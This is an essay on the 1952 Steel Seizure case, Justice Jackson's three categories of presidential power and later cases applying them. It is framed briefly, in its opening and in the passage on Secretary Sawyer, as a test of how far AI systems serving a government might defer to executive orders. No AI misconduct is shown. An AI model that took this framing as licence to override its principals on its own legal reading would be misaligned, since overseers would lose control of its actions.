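# The Youngstown steel seizure case and whether AI systems should defer to an executive according to legislative authorization

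## What happened in the 1952 steel seizure?

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which lawyers call the Steel Seizure case, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no power to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Congress had not authorized the seizure, and Truman relied instead on the emergency and the powers of his office. Designers of AI systems that work for a government have to decide in advance how far those systems should comply when officials say an emergency justifies an order. The case offers one test, which is to check what the legislature has done about acts of that kind.

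In the United States, the executive branch, which carries out the law, consists of the president and those under him. Congress, the legislature, makes law by passing statutes. An injunction is a court order to do something or, as in this case, to stop doing it. A judge who agrees with the outcome but has separate reasons can write a concurring opinion, and a judge who disagrees with the outcome can write a dissent. Deference means accepting another's judgment or order without deciding the matter afresh. For example, a court defers to a president when it takes his word that an emergency exists.

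### The wage dispute and the order

The war in Korea began in June 1950. According to the Truman Library's *Background Essay on the Steel Strike of 1952*, Truman first wanted to pay for it with higher taxes and to limit inflation with credit controls. After many Americans objected, the government used an Office of Price Stabilization to cap the price of steel and a Wage Stabilization Board to try to limit wage increases. This put the government in the middle of the steel negotiations, because the companies would not raise wages without permission to raise prices.

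The contracts between the steel companies and the United Steelworkers expired on 31 December 1951, and the union gave notice that it would strike then. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and on 22 December Truman sent it to the Wage Stabilization Board. In a statement that day, he complained that the leading companies had made no counterproposals on any economic item and warned that the defense effort could never recover a lost day of steel production (Truman Library, 1951). The union agreed to postpone the strike. In March 1952 the board proposed a raise of 26 cents an hour. According to the Robert H. Jackson Center, the union would have accepted it, but the companies would not unless they could charge $12 a ton more than the government then permitted. On 4 April the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

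Truman announced Executive Order 10340 on radio and television at 10:30 p.m. on 8 April. In its preamble he cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, the fighting in Korea and the need for steel in weapons and atomic energy. He based his authority on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as commander in chief, without naming a particular statute. He instructed the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the steel companies' plants and run them, and gave him the power to set the terms of employment. The companies could keep paying dividends.

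Sawyer immediately called on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, under his regulations and directions. The companies obeyed under protest and went to court. The union called off the strike.

The next morning Truman reported to Congress in a message more tentative than the order. Chief Justice Fred Vinson later quoted it at length in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman wrote that government operation of the mills was "thoroughly distasteful" to him. He conceded that Congress might prefer one of the alternatives, which were to allow a shutdown, grant the price increase or make the men keep working without a contract. He did not think immediate legislation was essential. Twelve days later he wrote to the president of the Senate that Congress could reject his course of action. Members introduced bills and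 some called for impeachment, but Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

### What the statutes allowed

Two statutes let a president take industrial property under certain conditions. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, he could place a compulsory order with a producer for goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed. If the producer refused or failed to fill the order in the time allowed, the president could take immediate possession of the plant. Nobody had placed such an order with the Youngstown company, as its lawyers pointed out in the complaint printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). The government's own lawyers had doubts about section 18 because they were not sure that it covered a failure caused by a strike, and because the government did not usually buy steel directly from the mills.

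The other statute was the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title II let the president requisition equipment and acquire land and buildings by condemnation, the legal procedure for taking private property for public use and compensating the owner. The government told the Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute and did not claim that either one supported the order.

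A third statute, the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, dealt with strikes themselves. Usually called the Taft-Hartley Act, it had become law over Truman's veto. It let the president appoint a board of inquiry into a strike that threatened national health or safety and then ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If the parties had still not settled, he was to report to Congress with his recommendations. Congress had deliberately left a seizure power out of the act. The wartime seizure powers had just lapsed, and telephone and coal strikes had drawn legislators' attention to the subject. The House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the president seize plants to protect public health and security. The Senate's labor committee had also considered a general seizure power but preferred to pass a special law if a particular emergency called for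 one. Truman thought it unfair to use Taft-Hartley in 1952 against a union that had already put off its strike for longer than 80 days.

### From the district court to the Supreme Court

On 9 April Judge Alexander Holtzoff denied the companies' first request to halt the seizure. Judge David Pine heard fuller argument on 24 and 25 April. Holmes Baldridge, who appeared for the government, claimed such sweeping presidential power that newspapers and members of Congress attacked his claims, and Truman had to disown them in public. Pine ruled against the government, and on 30 April he issued a preliminary injunction that barred Sawyer from keeping the plants. The steelworkers walked out, but soon went back at Truman's request. Also on 30 April, the court of appeals voted five to four to grant a stay, which suspends a lower court's order while a higher court considers it. The Supreme Court took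 the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and decided against the president by six votes to three on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, first explained why the Court should decide the case so early. The harm to operating businesses would be hard to measure in money, and earlier cases left it doubtful that the owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. He then argued that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave the president that power, expressly or by fair implication, and in 1947 Congress had refused to adopt seizure as a way of settling labor disputes.

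The government therefore had to rely on the Constitution, but it pointed to no express words granting the power. It argued that the power followed from the president's powers and duties taken together: he holds the executive power, must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and commands the armed forces. Black answered that cases about commanders in a theater of war did not apply to a labor dispute at home, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He reasoned that the president's duty to execute the laws implied that someone else made them. He also observed that the order was structured like a statute, with a preamble of reasons, a policy and a grant of power to an official to make further rules. In his view, only Congress could adopt such a policy, and it had not lost that power even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without congressional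 authority.

Under Black's reasoning, a president has no power to act unless a statute or the Constitution grants it, however grave the emergency. It makes no difference whether Congress refused to grant the power or never considered it. The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and most took a less absolute view.

Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but based his own reasoning on the history of the legislation. In his concurrence, collected in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits. He read the 1947 act as a decision by Congress to withhold the seizure power, as binding as if the act had said so explicitly. He accepted that a long and unbroken practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could add to the meaning of "executive Power", but he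 found only three comparable seizures, all between June and December 1941, and thought them far too few to establish such a practice.

William Douglas argued that only Congress could authorize the seizure or make it lawful afterwards, because seizing a plant takes property, the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and only Congress can raise the funds. The emergency, he wrote, "did not create power". He added that a kindly president was using seizure to raise wages, but another might use it to hold wages down and curb the unions.

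Harold Burton thought it decisive that Congress had prescribed procedures for this kind of emergency and had kept seizure for itself. He left open what the president could do if an invasion or attack were imminent. Among the majority, Tom Clark, who agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion, came closest to the president's position. He believed that the Constitution grants extensive authority in a grave national emergency, but that the president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down. If there is none, Clark thought, the president's power depends on how serious the situation is. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a ship seized on the president's instructions when Congress had authorized seizing only vessels sailing in the other direction. He also noted that the government had never explained why it could not have used section 18. Officials could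 act quickly under a compulsory order, as in September 1918, when they served one on a Pennsylvania stamping company and seized its plant the same day.

Robert Jackson wrote the remaining concurrence. He sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had authorized them, forbidden them or been silent, and he put the steel seizure in the forbidden group.

### The case for Truman

Chief Justice Vinson dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. Without defending unlimited presidential power, he argued that Truman was carrying out the will of Congress. Since June 1950 Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid to allies, and it had also enacted a program to stabilize prices. In Vinson's view, Truman had to prevent a strike that would wreck the defense program, and he couldn't do so by granting the companies a price increase without wrecking the stabilization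 program. He seized the mills to preserve both programs until Congress could decide, much as a court grants a stay to preserve the status quo. Truman told Congress about the seizure the next morning and promised to abide by its decision.

Vinson also relied on facts that the companies had not contested. The secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, had sworn that a stoppage would immediately and seriously cut the production of essential weapons. Military goods used 84 percent of certain alloy steels. Ammunition used 35 percent of another form of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. Vinson argued that no statute prohibited seizure and that the Taft-Hartley procedure was optional. Truman had instead gone through the Wage Stabilization Board, which delayed the strike by 99 days, 19 more than an injunction could have.

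Vinson's dissent also relied on history. Lincoln had seized the rail and telegraph lines into Washington without a statute, and Congress had later confirmed his power to do so. President Taft had withdrawn public oil lands from sale although a statute declared them open to purchase, and the Supreme Court had upheld him. Vinson mocked what he called the majority's "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, under which the president could only send Congress a recommendation and wait while the programs Congress had enacted collapsed.

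The dissent's strongest argument is that no statute prohibited the seizure. A legislature that votes against granting a power has not passed a law against using it, and Frankfurter had to treat a rejected amendment and some committee reports as though they were statutory text. The dissent's claim that the seizure was temporary is weaker. Truman's order set no end date. Sawyer was to return each plant when he judged that the government no longer needed it, so the seizure would continue for as long as Congress did nothing. Truman could instead have ordered a short seizure that would lapse unless Congress approved it, an arrangement whose legality Frankfurter had expressly left open.

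### The strike and the supply of arms

The government returned the mills on the afternoon of 2 June, and the steelworkers struck within hours. The strike lasted 53 days. It prevented the production of more than 19 million tons of steel, about nine-tenths of two months' output, and put some 1.5 million people out of work. It ended on 24 July on roughly the terms the union had sought in the spring. The litigation may have prolonged the dispute. In early May the two sides had reached a tentative deal at the White House, but the companies backed out when they learned that the Supreme Court had taken the case and had barred any change in wages while it was pending.

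The strike certainly hurt arms production, but it is harder to say whether it left the army in Korea short of supplies. By mid-June, plants that made tanks, trucks, bazooka rockets and mortar shells had closed or cut their shifts to a half or a quarter, although the union let some members go back to finish the most critical defense orders. On 22 July the army shut its largest shell-making plant for lack of steel. Two days later Truman showed the head of U.S. Steel and the president of the union secret figures on the damage to the war effort, and the two men settled that afternoon.

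But soldiers were already short of ammunition. Lane (2003), in *Steel for Bodies*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, found reports of a chronic shortage circulating in Washington in January 1952, three months before the seizure. That month the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that even the combat lines had shortages. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the Eighth Army in Korea for 22 months, complained of shortages almost daily. A Senate subcommittee held nine days of hearings in 1953, identified many contributing factors and found it hard to assign responsibility. Army officials blamed an early belief that Korea would be only a police action, requirements that kept growing, and slow production lines. Lane put more weight on defense budgets and on a strategy that relied on mobilizing after a war had begun. At most, the strike worsened a shortage that had other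 causes.

The weakest claim was that a strike would bring immediate disaster. Truman's advisers had told him that even a ten-day strike would endanger the war effort. TIME's *STEEL*, an article written after the brief spring walkouts, reported that those stoppages had reduced output by 2.5 million tons, yet steel was still so plentiful that some varieties had no buyers and middlemen were cutting their prices. Losing a few days of production is not a fair test of a long strike. The long strike did real harm, but that harm built up over weeks.

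Those weeks matter because they gave the government time to seek or use legal authority, which it eventually did. On 12 June it began placing direct orders for steel, which removed one of its lawyers' objections to section 18, and by 19 July the press expected a seizure under that section within a week. The prospect of seizure helped bring the companies back to negotiations. Congress also had weeks to act, and passed nonbinding resolutions urging Truman to invoke Taft-Hartley, which he still declined to do.

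Sawyer had none of this information on the night of 8 April. He had the president's word that the danger was immediate, and no way to test it before he had to act. The legal position was much easier to check. Nobody had placed an order under section 18 or begun condemnation proceedings, Taft-Hartley contained no power of seizure, and the government conceded in court that it had no statute to rely on. An AI system in Sawyer's place could have established that evening that Congress had not authorized the seizure, while the truth about the steel supply took months to come out.

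## How do Justice Jackson's three categories work?

Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that a president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on whether he and Congress are acting together or at odds. No statute authorized the steel seizure, but that did not settle the question for Jackson. He also asked whether Congress had ignored the subject, which might leave the president some room to act, or had dealt with it in a way that ruled the seizure out.

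Jackson developed the three categories quickly. In *Justice Jackson's draft opinions in The Steel Seizure Cases*, White found typed drafts from 7 and 8 May 1952, several days before the Court heard argument, including a much shorter version of the categories. White thinks Jackson probably had in mind a 1921 opinion by Judge Augustus Hand about whether a president could stop a company from landing a telegraph cable on the American coast. Hand would have deferred to Congress and the president when they agreed and to Congress when they disagreed. When Congress had done nothing, he would have asked what its silence meant. Jackson kept a handwritten note on Hand's opinion, but the note is undated and no draft cites the case before 29 May, so the influence is likely but not certain.

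### What each category means

The category of an act affects how much legal power the president has and how skeptically a court should examine his claim to it.

| What Congress has done | What the president can rely on | How a court should treat his claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** the act, expressly or by implication | His own constitutional powers plus all that Congress can delegate | It should strongly presume that the act is valid, and challengers bear a heavy burden of persuasion |
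| Been **silent**, neither granting nor denying the power | His own powers, in an area where Congress may have authority too | Jackson set no fixed standard and expected the result to depend on events |
| **Forbidden** the act, expressly or by implication | His own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter | It should be cautious, and can uphold him only if Congress has no power to control the subject |

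When Congress authorizes a president's act, the act combines the powers of both branches, so Jackson considered the president's authority to be "at its maximum." He reasoned that if a court strikes down such an act, it is usually because the federal government as a whole lacks the power.

But authorization does not make every act lawful. Jackson counted only the powers that Congress "can delegate", and the Constitution may prevent Congress from delegating some of them. According to *Robert Jackson and Non Delegation* (2021), his wording and one of his footnotes show that he believed in limits on what Congress could delegate to the president personally, as opposed to agencies and independent boards. An authorized act can also violate individual rights. In *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, Louis Fisher gives the example of the measures against Japanese Americans during the Second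 World War, which President Franklin Roosevelt and Congress both supported but which were later condemned as unconstitutional.

When Congress has been silent, the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this area "a zone of twilight" because the president and Congress might share authority over it, or it might be uncertain how that authority was divided. He thought congressional inertia could, at least in practice, "enable, if not invite" a president to act. A test of the president's power would probably depend on "the imperatives of events and contemporary imponderables" rather than on legal theory.

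A footnote to Jackson's opinion gives the example of Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the procedure that lets a prisoner make the government justify his detention to a judge. The Constitution implies that habeas corpus may be suspended in a rebellion or invasion but does not specify who may suspend it. Lincoln claimed the power for himself despite a judicial challenge, and Congress ratified his action in 1863.

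Jackson's third category, "forbidden" for short, covers any measure "incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress", so a president can fall into it without violating an explicit prohibition. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", though he may still have some. For example, Congress cannot take away his command of the army and navy, although only Congress can provide them. A court can uphold a president in this category only by ruling that Congress may not act on the subject. Jackson wanted judges to be cautious about presidential claims in this category because a president who wins one has a power that Congress cannot check.

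### How Jackson sorted the seizure

Jackson first ruled out the authorized category because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. In his view, this also meant the government could not rely on many of the precedents its lawyers had cited for their broad language about presidential power, because Congress had authorized the president to act in those cases. One was *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which concerned a president's power under an act of Congress dealing with foreign affairs.

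Jackson then considered whether Congress had been silent, and decided that it had not left the seizure of private property "an open field" because three statutory policies already covered it. The Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act dealt with the government's own supplies, and the Taft-Hartley Act dealt with strikes that threatened the wider economy. Truman had invoked none of them for the seizure. Jackson concluded that a president who chose "a different and inconsistent way of his own" could not blame Congress for failing to legislate.

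None of the three statutes expressly prohibited other seizures. Jackson's crucial step was to infer a prohibition from the rules Congress had set for when and how the government could take property or stop a strike. He treated those rules as limits on the president even when the president did not claim to be using the statutes.

That left only the third category, in which the President acts against the will of Congress. Truman could win there only if the seizure of strike-bound industries was "within his domain and beyond control by Congress". Jackson examined the constitutional clauses the government cited and found no such power in any of them.

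The government argued that the clause vesting "the executive Power" in the president gave him every executive power a government could have. Jackson asked why the framers would then have listed specific powers, including trivial ones such as the power to require written opinions from the heads of departments.

The government next relied on the president's role as commander in chief. Jackson replied that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to maintain a navy, so Congress has the main responsibility for supplying them. He also cited the Third Amendment, under which the military can house soldiers in private homes during a war only "in a manner to be prescribed by law". If a commander needed a law to take over a house for his troops, Jackson saw no reason why the president could take over a steel mill without one.

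The government also cited the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Jackson read this duty together with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. He concluded that the duty gives the president authority only as far as the law reaches, and that private owners have a right under the amendment not to have him exceed it.

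### How Vinson read the same laws

Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same statutes. The Selective Service Act allowed the government to seize a plant that failed to fill a government order, or a steel producer that failed to allocate steel as directed. Vinson reasoned that because Congress had allowed seizures in cases that were not necessarily crucial to national defense, it could hardly have meant to prohibit them when the whole defense program was at risk.

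Vinson also argued that Congress had accepted the Wage Stabilization Board as an alternative to Taft-Hartley for such strikes. The Defense Production Act called for effective ways to settle labor disputes affecting defense, and Truman had given that job to the board. In 1951 some members of Congress tried to take the job away from the board, and Vinson treated their failure as evidence that Congress had accepted the arrangement.

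Vinson did not use Jackson's categories, but his reading would have moved the seizure from the forbidden category to the silent one, or perhaps to the authorized one if a duty to carry out the defense and price programs implied a power to seize the mills. The government would then have had a much better chance. In Jackson's account of the silent category, the outcome can depend on events, and the companies had not contradicted the sworn statements about weapons production. In the forbidden category, a genuine emergency could not make the seizure lawful unless Congress lacked power over the subject. Vinson complained that the majority's approach made the gravity of the emergency legally irrelevant.

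Jackson had the better reading of the Selective Service Act. If a president could seize any plant he considered essential, he would have little reason to place a compulsory order first and wait for the producer to miss the deadline. The government had doubted that the act covered a failure caused by a strike, but Justice Clark pointed out that earlier statutes applied when a producer "refused" to supply the government, while the 1948 act also applied when a producer "fails" to do so.

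Taft-Hartley is less helpful to Jackson. John W. Davis, arguing for the steel companies, conceded at oral argument that the president did not have to use it. But this is not enough to establish the seizure power Vinson defended. Congress had let the Wage Stabilization Board recommend settlements, and a Senate committee noted in 1951 that the parties were free to disregard them. Congress's tolerance of another way to mediate strikes does not show that it accepted another way to seize factories.

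Lawyers can disagree in the same way even when they accept Jackson's categories. Fisher describes a 2006 dispute about President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance program. Two attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, judged the program incompatible with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and put it in the forbidden category. Two weeks later the Justice Department put it at the opposite end of Jackson's framework, arguing that Congress had authorized it by authorizing military force after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

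### Emergencies and the use of force at home

The government's last argument was that presidents had acquired an inherent power to deal with emergencies. Inherent power is power a president claims from the Constitution itself, without a statute. Jackson objected that people used "inherent", "implied" and "emergency" interchangeably and without fixed meanings. He also thought the framers understood emergencies well and knew that they provide "a ready pretext for usurpation". Apart from allowing the suspension of habeas corpus, the framers made no express provision for extraordinary powers in a crisis. Jackson suspected that this was partly because they feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

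A president who gains power by declaring an emergency has a reason to declare one. If he also decides whether the emergency is real and when it ends, nobody else can easily correct him.

Jackson supported this argument with the recent history of three European countries. Germany's Weimar constitution, adopted after the First World War, let the president temporarily suspend individual rights if public safety was seriously disturbed or endangered. He did not need the agreement of the Reichstag, the parliament. Governments of every political persuasion used the power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all these rights, and nobody restored them.

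In France, only parliament could grant the government emergency powers under a "state of siege", and parliament could end them. In both world wars, the British Parliament gave ministers very broad powers, but it supervised the ministers and could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that a country can have emergency powers and stay free only if someone other than the executive controls those powers.

Three countries are not much evidence for such a general rule, and Germany differed from France and Britain in many other ways. Jackson admitted that the foreign experience "may be inconclusive" about whether a modern government should have emergency powers. He used it for the narrower purpose of showing the danger of letting an executive grant himself such powers.

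Jackson's argument also depended on a practical alternative, which was for Congress to pass emergency laws in advance and let the president activate them when necessary. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 statutory grants of emergency or wartime powers. Under such laws, the public could find out what the president was allowed to do, and the people affected could learn their rights. Legislators later quoted Jackson's opinion in the debates before they passed the National Emergencies Act and the War Powers Resolution, according to *Life and Afterlife in the Steel Seizure Case* (2022).

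But statutes of this kind work only if Congress anticipates a crisis or responds to it in time. Jackson knew that the Court could not make Congress do either, and wrote that only Congress "can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

Jackson was more generous to presidents who used force abroad. He would give "the widest latitude" to the president's command of the armed forces when it was turned "against the outside world for the security of our society", but not when a president turned it inward because of a lawful dispute between companies and workers, though a rebellion might be different. The government suggested that Truman, having sent troops to Korea on his own authority, had gained the power to seize the steel they needed. This particularly alarmed Jackson because a president could then increase his control over the country by starting a conflict somewhere else.

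Fisher calls this distinction between foreign and domestic affairs artificial because Congress has restricted wars abroad as well. In 1798 it authorized only naval action against France, and in *Little v. Barreme* the Supreme Court enforced a limit on the capture of ships. Fisher is right that Jackson's word "exclusive" overstates the president's control of military force. But Jackson did not think a president could ignore Congress whenever he acted abroad. In his footnote on *Curtiss-Wright*, he noted that the Court had suggested a president might act in foreign affairs without congressional authority, but not that he might act against a statute. He also accepted that Congress could interfere with military command "to some unknown extent". A court may therefore give more latitude to an order to use force abroad, but what Congress has done still matters.

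### Jackson as the president's lawyer

Jackson opened his opinion by saying that anyone who had advised a president in anxious times would see both the practical advantages and the grave dangers of undefined presidential powers. He had advised Roosevelt as attorney general in 1940 and 1941.

In the summer of 1940, Roosevelt wanted to trade Britain 50 old destroyers for the use of naval and air bases, but several statutes restricted the transfer of American warships. Casto (2010) recounts in *Attorney General Robert Jackson's Brief Encounter* that a preliminary draft of Jackson's legal opinion included the argument that Congress "could not by statute limit" the president's authority over the matter. Jackson deleted the argument from the final version.

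In the final version, Jackson advised that Congress had permitted the transfer of destroyers if the navy certified that they were not essential to national defense. He also advised that Congress had prohibited transferring some small torpedo boats then under construction. Britain received the destroyers but not those boats. In a 1952 footnote, Jackson cited this episode as an example of a president respecting Congress's limits.

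The classification was less obvious than that footnote suggests. Casto sees strong arguments that Congress had forbidden the destroyer deal too, and Jackson later acknowledged that "a respectable argument" could have been made against his conclusion. But Fisher believes the statute plainly allowed the deal once the navy had certified the ships. Jackson also decided under pressure. Roosevelt had said, perhaps jokingly, that heads would have to fall if his advisers could not find a way around the legal difficulties.

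An episode from 1941 was more awkward for Jackson. That June, Roosevelt seized North American Aviation's strike-bound aircraft plant in California, and Jackson publicly defended the seizure. He said it rested on "the aggregate of the Presidential powers derived from the Constitution itself and from statutes", an argument close to the one Truman's lawyers made 11 years later. Vinson quoted the statement at length in his dissent.

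Jackson replied in another footnote that the two seizures were very different, because none of the facts that supported seizing North American's plant applied to the steel mills. North American had binding contracts to supply the government, and Congress had expressly authorized the seizure of plants that refused to comply with government orders. The company had all but consented. The strike broke the union's agreement, national labor leaders approved of the seizure, and pickets were forcibly keeping workers away from government-owned machinery.

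These differences are substantial, and under Jackson's categories they would have made the 1941 seizure much easier to defend. But the defense he gave at the time, as Vinson quoted it, relied on the president's general duties and did not mention the statute on seizures. Jackson seems to have recognized the problem, because he added that he would not let "earlier partisan advocacy" bind his judgment as a judge. His reply shows how much it can matter who applies the categories, since he had looked for a legal basis for what the president wanted to do when he was Roosevelt's lawyer but could ask as a judge whether Congress had left room for it.

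### Power, scrutiny and obedience

Jackson called his categories "a somewhat over-simplified grouping" and said they distinguished the legal consequences only roughly. William Rehnquist, Jackson's law clerk in 1952, wrote as a justice in 1981 that presidential acts fall along a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition. Fisher likewise treats the categories as a starting point for analysis, not a formula that can settle every dispute.

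Jackson's categories describe how much lawful power a president has and how closely a court should examine his claim to it. Courts presume that an act Congress has authorized is valid, and they examine an act it has forbidden with caution. In that sense Jackson proposed graduated deference, which varies with what Congress has done. But he proposed it for courts reviewing a president's legal authority, and he did not say how willing a subordinate should be to carry out the president's orders.

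The justices heard from both sides, had several weeks to decide, and could order the government to return the mills, but Sawyer, as a subordinate, had to act on the night he received the order. He might reasonably have thought he should obey a doubtful order until a court ruled on it, or refuse any order he believed was unlawful. Jackson's categories are compatible with either view. They would help Sawyer judge whether the order was lawful, but he would need a separate rule for what to do if it probably was not.

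The steel executives faced the same problem when Sawyer appointed them to run their own mills for the government. According to the transcript of the oral argument, Fairless, the head of U.S. Steel, replied that neither Sawyer nor the president had any authority to take the company's property. He promised that the company would go to court, but he agreed to serve "under protest" and obeyed the order until a judge could decide.

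## How do courts decide whether Congress authorized an order?

Which of Jackson's categories applies depends on what Congress has done, and Congress rarely leaves a clear answer. It usually legislates in general terms, years before the disputed order, and often with a different problem in mind. Judges have to work out from those older laws whether Congress authorized the order, forbade it or never addressed it. Since 1952 they have argued more about how to read those laws than about the categories.

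Courts were slow to adopt the categories. In *The Elusive Zone of Twilight*, Coenen and Sullivan (2021) found only two lower-court opinions that used them before 1971. In 1981 a majority of the Supreme Court called them "analytically useful", and in 2008 the Court described them as the accepted framework for disputes over presidential power.

### The claims against Iran

The 1981 case arose from the Iran hostage crisis. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency after Iranians seized the American embassy in 1979, and he froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president control foreign property and transactions in an emergency that comes mainly from abroad. American companies were suing Iran,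 and some had obtained attachments, which are court orders that hold a defendant's property in case the defendant loses. In January 1981 the United States agreed to end the lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal in return for the hostages' release. Carter cancelled the attachments, and President Ronald Reagan suspended the lawsuits. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that claimed about $3.4 million from Iran, challenged both steps.

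Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, readily found that Congress had specifically authorized the president to cancel the attachments, because IEEPA let a president "nullify" and "void" the exercise of rights in foreign property. To defend suspending the lawsuits, the government relied on IEEPA and on the Hostage Act, an 1868 law about Americans imprisoned abroad, but Rehnquist admitted that neither specifically authorized a president to suspend claims in American courts.

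Rehnquist upheld the suspension anyway, and Coenen and Sullivan trace his reasoning. Although the two statutes did not cover the suspension, he thought they showed that Congress accepted broad presidential action in crises of this kind. Another law, the International Claims Settlement Act, had created a procedure for carrying out future settlements with foreign governments, and Congress had later amended it to deal with particular settlements. Rehnquist inferred that Congress expected presidents to keep making settlements. Presidents had settled such claims for many years without asking for the Senate's consent. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian agreement and passed nothing against it. Rehnquist relied here on acquiescence, the treatment of a legislature's inaction as acceptance of what the executive does.

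This reasoning explains why he placed presidential acts on a spectrum. In the text reproduced by Open Casebook, he wrote that such acts fit especially poorly into three categories during international crises, which Congress can hardly foresee. The spectrum let him place the suspension close to the authorized end and give the president most of the benefits of authorization without finding that Congress had granted it.

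Tribe (2016), in *Transcending the Youngstown Triptych*, objects that the Court treated several "not-quite authorizations" as signs that Congress had accepted the president's act, although very similar ones had counted as signs of opposition in the steel case. He is right that a related statute can support either inference. A legislature that grants a related power may be comfortable with the president acting in that area, or may have granted all it meant to grant. But the two cases differed. The statutes in 1952 set conditions for taking property, and Truman had not followed them. The Claims Settlement Act set no conditions on making a settlement and was written on the assumption that presidents would make them. The history of such settlements was also much longer than that of the three 1941 seizures, which Justice Frankfurter had found too few.

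Rehnquist warned that his decision was narrow, but the Court later went further. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it considered whether a California insurance law conflicted with agreements the president had made with Germany, Austria and France. The agreements could override the state law only if they were valid. The Court said they were, because presidents had made such agreements for some 200 years and Congress had acquiesced throughout. Coenen and Sullivan point out that this time the Court did not cite even loosely related statutes.

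### Military commissions and a Texas death sentence

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the president cited statutes as authority for his order but lost because of other provisions in them. In November 2001 George W. Bush ordered that military commissions, which are courts run by the armed forces, could try foreigners suspected of terrorism. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver, challenged the commission set to try him. The government relied on the resolution authorizing military force that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September, and on the code of military justice, which recognizes military commissions.

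The Court found nothing in the resolution that enlarged the president's power to create commissions. The code recognized them on the condition that their procedures matched those of ordinary military trials as far as practicable and that they complied with the law of war, including the Geneva Conventions. Bush's commissions could exclude the accused from parts of his own trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a concurrence that Coenen and Sullivan quote, wrote that the laws authorized some military courts but also set limits, "at least two of which control this case". Kennedy reasoned that if the president had exceeded those limits, the commissions belonged in the forbidden category.

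Jackson had drawn a similar inference in the steel case, but from statutes that Truman did not claim to be using. Kennedy's inference was easier to defend because Bush's lawyers did claim to be using the code, and an executive who relies on a grant of power can hardly object to its limits. Congress authorized commissions under new rules a few months later.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is less convincing. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to, and the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review cases like his. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court ruled, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, that it could.

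The government first argued that the Senate had authorized the memorandum by consenting to the treaties. Roberts replied that the treaties were "non-self-executing", meaning that they bound the country internationally but had no force in American courts until Congress passed a law. He also concluded that, because the Senate had understood this, the treaties implicitly prohibited the president from giving them domestic force by himself. That put the memorandum in the forbidden category, where congressional acquiescence could not justify it.

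The government also relied on *Dames & Moore* and the other cases about settling claims. Roberts accepted that a long, unbroken practice could raise a presumption that Congress had consented, but the government could not name one earlier president who had ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. The practice of settling commercial claims did not cover such orders.

Roberts had good reasons for rejecting the second argument, but his answer to the first treated a lack of authorization as a prohibition. Senators who agree to a treaty without giving it domestic force may have left the matter for later. Coenen and Sullivan also ask how the president could have relied on some other source of power to do the same thing if the treaties prohibited the memorandum. Roberts never explained why he needed to examine that possibility.

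### A passport that the president refused to change

Classifying the order was easy in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Menachem Zivotofsky was an American citizen born in Jerusalem. Section 214(d) of a 2002 statute let his parents ask the State Department to record Israel as his birthplace on his passport. The department refused because successive presidents had declined to recognize any country's sovereignty over Jerusalem. The refusal conflicted with the statute, so the Court put it in the forbidden category and said the president could rely only on powers the Constitution gives to him alone.

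The president won. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that only the president may recognize foreign states and governments. He drew this power partly from the clause that has the president receive ambassadors, and partly from the need for the country to speak with one voice. Congress could regulate passports in many ways, but it could not use them to make the president contradict his decision on recognition. Roberts, now dissenting, wrote that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

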